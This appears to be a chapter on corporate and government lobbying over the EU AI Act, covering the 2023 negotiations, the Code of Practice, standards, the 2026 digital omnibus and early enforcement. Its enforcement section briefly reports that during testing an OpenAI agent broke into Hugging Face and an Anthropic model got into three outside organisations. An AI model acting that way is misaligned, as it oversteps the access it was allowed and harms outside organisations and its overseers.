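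Of the 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials reported in 2023, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. These figures measure access to officials, but not whether the meetings had any effect.

### The reversal by France, Germany and Italy

The American companies' most useful allies were European. Social Europe reported that Mistral, a Paris start-up only a few months old, opened a Brussels office in the summer of 2023 and put Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, in charge of EU relations. He wrote that Parliament's text would in practice ban European language models, and he helped organise an open letter against it from 150 European companies. The German start-up Aleph Alpha lobbied its own government.

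On 9 November 2023, at a technical meeting of the Council, representatives of several governments opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's negotiators ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The firm attributes the change of position by Germany, France and Italy to pressure from national AI companies. The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation". According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, developers would choose whether to sign a code of conduct, which would bind those that signed but carry no penalties at first.

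Lobbying is a good explanation for France's position, since Mistral's lobbyist was a former member of the government, but a weaker one for Italy's, since Italy had no developer of similar standing. The three governments may also have wanted a European rival to OpenAI and thought that rules would get in the way. That would be industrial policy, whether mistaken or correct, rather than capture.

Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. The three governments did not get the self-regulation they had asked for. The table compares the main requests with the result.

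| Request | Who made it | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Codes of conduct without initial penalties | France, Germany, Italy | Refused: binding duties, with fines from August 2026 |
| Rules for applications and none for models | Microsoft, OpenAI | Refused |
| Rules for only the most capable models | Google | Partly granted: heavier duties for those models, lighter ones for the rest |
| No duty to use independent experts | Microsoft | Granted |
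| No disclosure of copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Refused: developers must publish a summary of training content |
| Exemption for models not on the market | Microsoft | Largely granted, through an exemption for research and testing |

Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large technology companies lost three of the six points, partly won one, and won the two that most affect outside scrutiny of what happens inside a laboratory. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) therefore went too far in concluding that they had captured the process.

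### The threshold and the open-source exemption

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can add models below this threshold or change the threshold, and a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

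When negotiators set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute in December 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's newly announced Gemini Ultra were probably the only models above it. The threshold therefore imposed extra obligations on the two leading companies and spared Mistral, Aleph Alpha and, for the time being, Meta. Mistral's advantage was brief, because by mid-2025 Epoch AI listed one of its models above the threshold. Aleph Alpha never trained a model that large and later stopped competing with the leading laboratories.

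The open-source exemption covers developers that publish a model's parameters, design and instructions for use under a free licence. They do not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers owe to regulators and business customers, but they must still respect copyright and summarise their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. It benefited Mistral, as well as universities and small laboratories that give their models away. Meta gained less, because Commission guidelines of July 2025 ruled out licences that limit the number of users, and Meta's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

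Some of this burden fell on other small firms. A start-up that builds hiring software on an open model has to meet the high-risk rules, and the model's developer may give it less information to help it comply.

Mistral's image as a small European challenger also became harder to defend. In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which Jacobin (2024) took as proof that the image was false. Microsoft reportedly invested €15 million, under 1 per cent of Mistral's €2 billion valuation, so it had little control over the company. But the deal gave Microsoft a stake in the success of a company that had opposed these rules.

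### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk but doesn't specify how much testing is enough or who should do it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills that gap. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code and show compliance by following it. Those that don't sign have to convince the regulator in some other way.

Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants took part in workshops, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Yoshua Bengio was among those responsible for the safety rules. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and just over three weeks before developers' duties began.

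Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to the drafters of the AI Code of Practice. Some of that access was unavoidable, since nobody else had tested models as large as theirs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission opposing the Code.

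The text became shorter and looser. The third draft had 18 commitments and the final version has 12, and the drafters dropped many of the second draft's specific performance measures. The copyright chapter lost some of its firmer wording, and groups representing authors and musicians said it failed to protect them.

The change to the list of risks matters more. The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the biggest models had to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks to consider. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. Under the final Code, developers are told to look for risks to fundamental rights, but only four risks always require a full assessment: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Critics of talk about AI catastrophe fear that rules on extreme harms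 will displace rules on ordinary ones, and this is the closest example so far. The drafters could answer that the Act's high-risk rules already dealt with discrimination by hiring and credit systems. Those rules were then still due to start in August 2026.

By contrast, the Code brought back outside evaluation for models with systemic risk, after Microsoft had succeeded in keeping independent experts out of the Act. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. The second exception could cover many cases while there are so few qualified evaluators.

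By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and several small European firms. Google signed but warned that the rules might slow AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, especially the copyright part, as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer signed.

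Companies seem to have minded the safety chapter less than the copyright one. Most had already published safety plans, so they were already doing much of what the safety chapter required. A written copyright policy, however, might help a publisher in a lawsuit against them. Meta had another reason to object, because it could not monitor the users of its open-weight models.

### Who writes the technical standards

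The Act's high-risk rules depend on technical standards. For example, the Act requires a hiring system to be appropriately accurate, and a standard is supposed to define that in terms an engineer can test. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

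National bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR send delegates to the committee and cast the votes. Volunteers do the work, and their employers generally pay for their time, which favours large firms. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the committee's members. Consumer groups and trade unions can comment but cannot vote.

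A committee may need company engineers to write a standard that anyone can apply, so a majority of them is not in itself capture. But few outsiders see the early drafts, so it is hard to find out which delegate weakened which clause. The committee missed its original 2025 deadline.

### Why unfinished rules attract lobbyists

*Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran 2025) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when lawmakers leave details to an agency. Groll and O'Halloran had the US Congress in mind, but their reasoning applies fairly well to the EU.

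The model has a legislature, an agency and an industry, and it represents a rule's strictness as a number. The industry wants this number to be 0, the legislature and the agency each want some positive number, and each of them loses the square of the distance between what it wanted and what it got. An unpredictable event, such as a new technology, then makes a rule turn out stricter or looser than intended. The agency and the industry see this event before the agency writes its rule, but the legislature has to pass its law without knowing about it. So the legislature sets a starting rule and limits how far the agency may depart from it. It gives the agency more freedom when it is more uncertain.

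The industry can lobby at two stages. It can offer legislators contributions in return for a favourable law. After the agency proposes a rule, it can also push that rule down by some amount e, using technical comments, publicity or lawsuits. This costs the industry α × e² and costs the agency β × e, for instance in staff time. If the agency wants strictness x and its limit doesn't get in the way, the result is:

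final strictness = x − β ÷ (2α)

In this invented example, an agency wants a strictness of 10 and the industry has an α of 0.5. The table sets the unpredictable event to zero.

| Agency's cost of resisting (β) | Agency proposes | Industry pushes it down by | Final strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the agency proposes far stricter rules than it wants, and the industry bargains it down to exactly the strictness the agency wanted. In the last row, a fight would cost the agency so much that it proposes nothing, and the industry gets its way without lobbying. The model's main result is that the threat of lobbying can be enough. Lobbying totals can therefore overstate or understate the industry's influence, since in this table the industry lobbies hardest where it gains least.

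A legislature that foresees this should choose an agency stricter than itself. If it wants a strictness of 6 and β is 4, it does best with an agency that wants 10. It should also fund the agency well, because a regulator with plenty of staff has a lower β. The EU did little to fund its agency. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

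Some of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. It treats industry as a single group that always opposes regulation, so it excludes companies that want strict rules to hurt their rivals, and it can't explain why Anthropic signed a code that Meta refused to sign. It also leaves out groups that lobby for stricter rules. European officials don't depend on corporate contributions as American candidates do, and much of the detail of Europe's rules went to outside experts and standards bodies, which have no staff of their own to resist industry pressure.

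### The digital omnibus

Companies also sought changes to the Act itself. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, but on 19 November it proposed the "digital omnibus", a package that would delay parts of the Act and loosen privacy law.

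Both European and American companies wanted looser rules. The Stack reported that seven chief executives, including those of Mistral, SAP and ASML, signed an article calling for more lenient rules and met the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Five large American companies spent over €35 million on EU technology lobbying in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. In an analysis that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published in January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the omnibus with American companies' lobbying papers and found many of the same demands. They also blamed pressure from the Trump administration. These similarities don't prove who persuaded whom, particularly since European firms and several governments wanted the same changes.

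Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* explains that the official reason for the delay was that the technical standards, the guidance and many national regulators weren't ready. This was true, and a company can hardly prove that it meets a standard nobody has written. But companies supplied many members of the committee that was late with the standards, and they gained from the delay. There is no evidence that their delegates stalled on purpose.

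Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The table lists the main terms, most of them from the Council's announcement on *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

| Rule | Original start | New start | Who gains from the change |
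|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring or credit software | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Firms that sell or use them |
| High-risk systems inside products such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Manufacturers |
| AI in machinery | Same as other products | Machinery law applies, and the Commission may add AI requirements | Machinery makers |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Developers of image, video and text generators |
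| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 | The public |
| Enforcement for general-purpose models | August 2026 | No change | Nobody |

The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules apply once the standards were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. Lawmakers instead made the rules apply on those dates, whether or not the standards are ready. Companies therefore got the longest delay the Commission had proposed, but they can't extend it by writing the standards slowly.

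The frontier developers got much less from the omnibus than the sellers of hiring software did. The chief executives had also asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models, but lawmakers did not change them. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. In her view, the companies will face the same duties in 2027. They may also use the extra time to ask for another delay.

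### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

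Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, describes supervision as very cooperative until August, when the office sent its first formal requests for information (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests assumed that developers had their documents ready and had signed the Code or could comply in another way.

The first hard case arose in summer 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open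 that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not fined a developer under these rules.

Any case would have to overcome the research exemption, because both incidents happened during testing and the Act generally doesn't cover testing before release. The Commission might argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far. Microsoft had asked in 2023 for unreleased models to stay outside the law, but its request doesn't explain the exemption, since the Council's and Parliament's drafts already exempted research. Few people argued about the clause at the time, but it could now determine whether two of the largest developers are fined.

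Fears about competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation as much as the lack of staff has, judging by a *New York Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a conservative German member of Parliament who in 2023 had opposed treating ChatGPT as high-risk, complained in autumn 2026 that enforcement was too weak. In November, several safety groups and researchers asked EU leaders to use every power in the Act and warned that its strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

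### Do simpler rules help small European firms?

Governments and companies defended nearly every change as help for small European firms. In 2023 the trade association DigitalEurope warned that the AI Act could regulate start-ups "out of existence" (ITPro, *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*). The argument has a sound basis, since the GDPR hurt small technology firms much more than large ones.

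This argument is most convincing for the delay to the high-risk rules. Once a standard exists, a firm with ten employees can follow it step by step. Without one, the firm has to pay consultants to guess what a regulator will accept, while a bank can use its own lawyers. The omnibus also simplified some duties for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

But the delay applies to companies of every size. A large company with fifty high-risk products saves more money than a start-up with one. If the aim had been to help small firms, lawmakers could have delayed the rules only for them.

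The argument is weakest for the 2023 proposal to exempt all foundation models from binding rules. The exemption would have helped Mistral, but also OpenAI and Google, which had far more to lose from such rules. It would have hurt the many European firms that build on other companies' models, because they would have been responsible for systems whose developers didn't have to give them any information. Mistral later signed the whole Code, which suggests that the duties it had fought were manageable, at least as the Code defined them.

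### The three views and the European case

The EU's rules give little support to the view that safety regulation protects the leading companies. The leading American companies lobbied against the duties, and the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute at first covered almost no other developers. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which favours incumbents, but the advantage is small when developers replace their models every few months. The rules could still become a barrier to smaller developers if the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged as training compute grows.

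Dilution explains much more of what happened. Companies and friendly governments removed independent experts from the Act, loosened the Code and delayed the high-risk rules, mostly after public attention had shifted elsewhere. Peltzman's expectation that politicians will weaken rules more often than they abandon them fits every stage. Yet the rules for general-purpose AI survived lobbying by the richest companies in the world and three of the EU's largest governments, and they carry heavier penalties than any American frontier law.

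Public attention helps explain which rules were added and which were delayed. Lawmakers included general-purpose models in the Act because of ChatGPT's fame. After xAI's Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people early in 2026, they added a ban on tools that make such pictures to a package meant to reduce regulation. The same package delayed the rules on hiring and credit software, which affects more people but had caused no comparable scandal.
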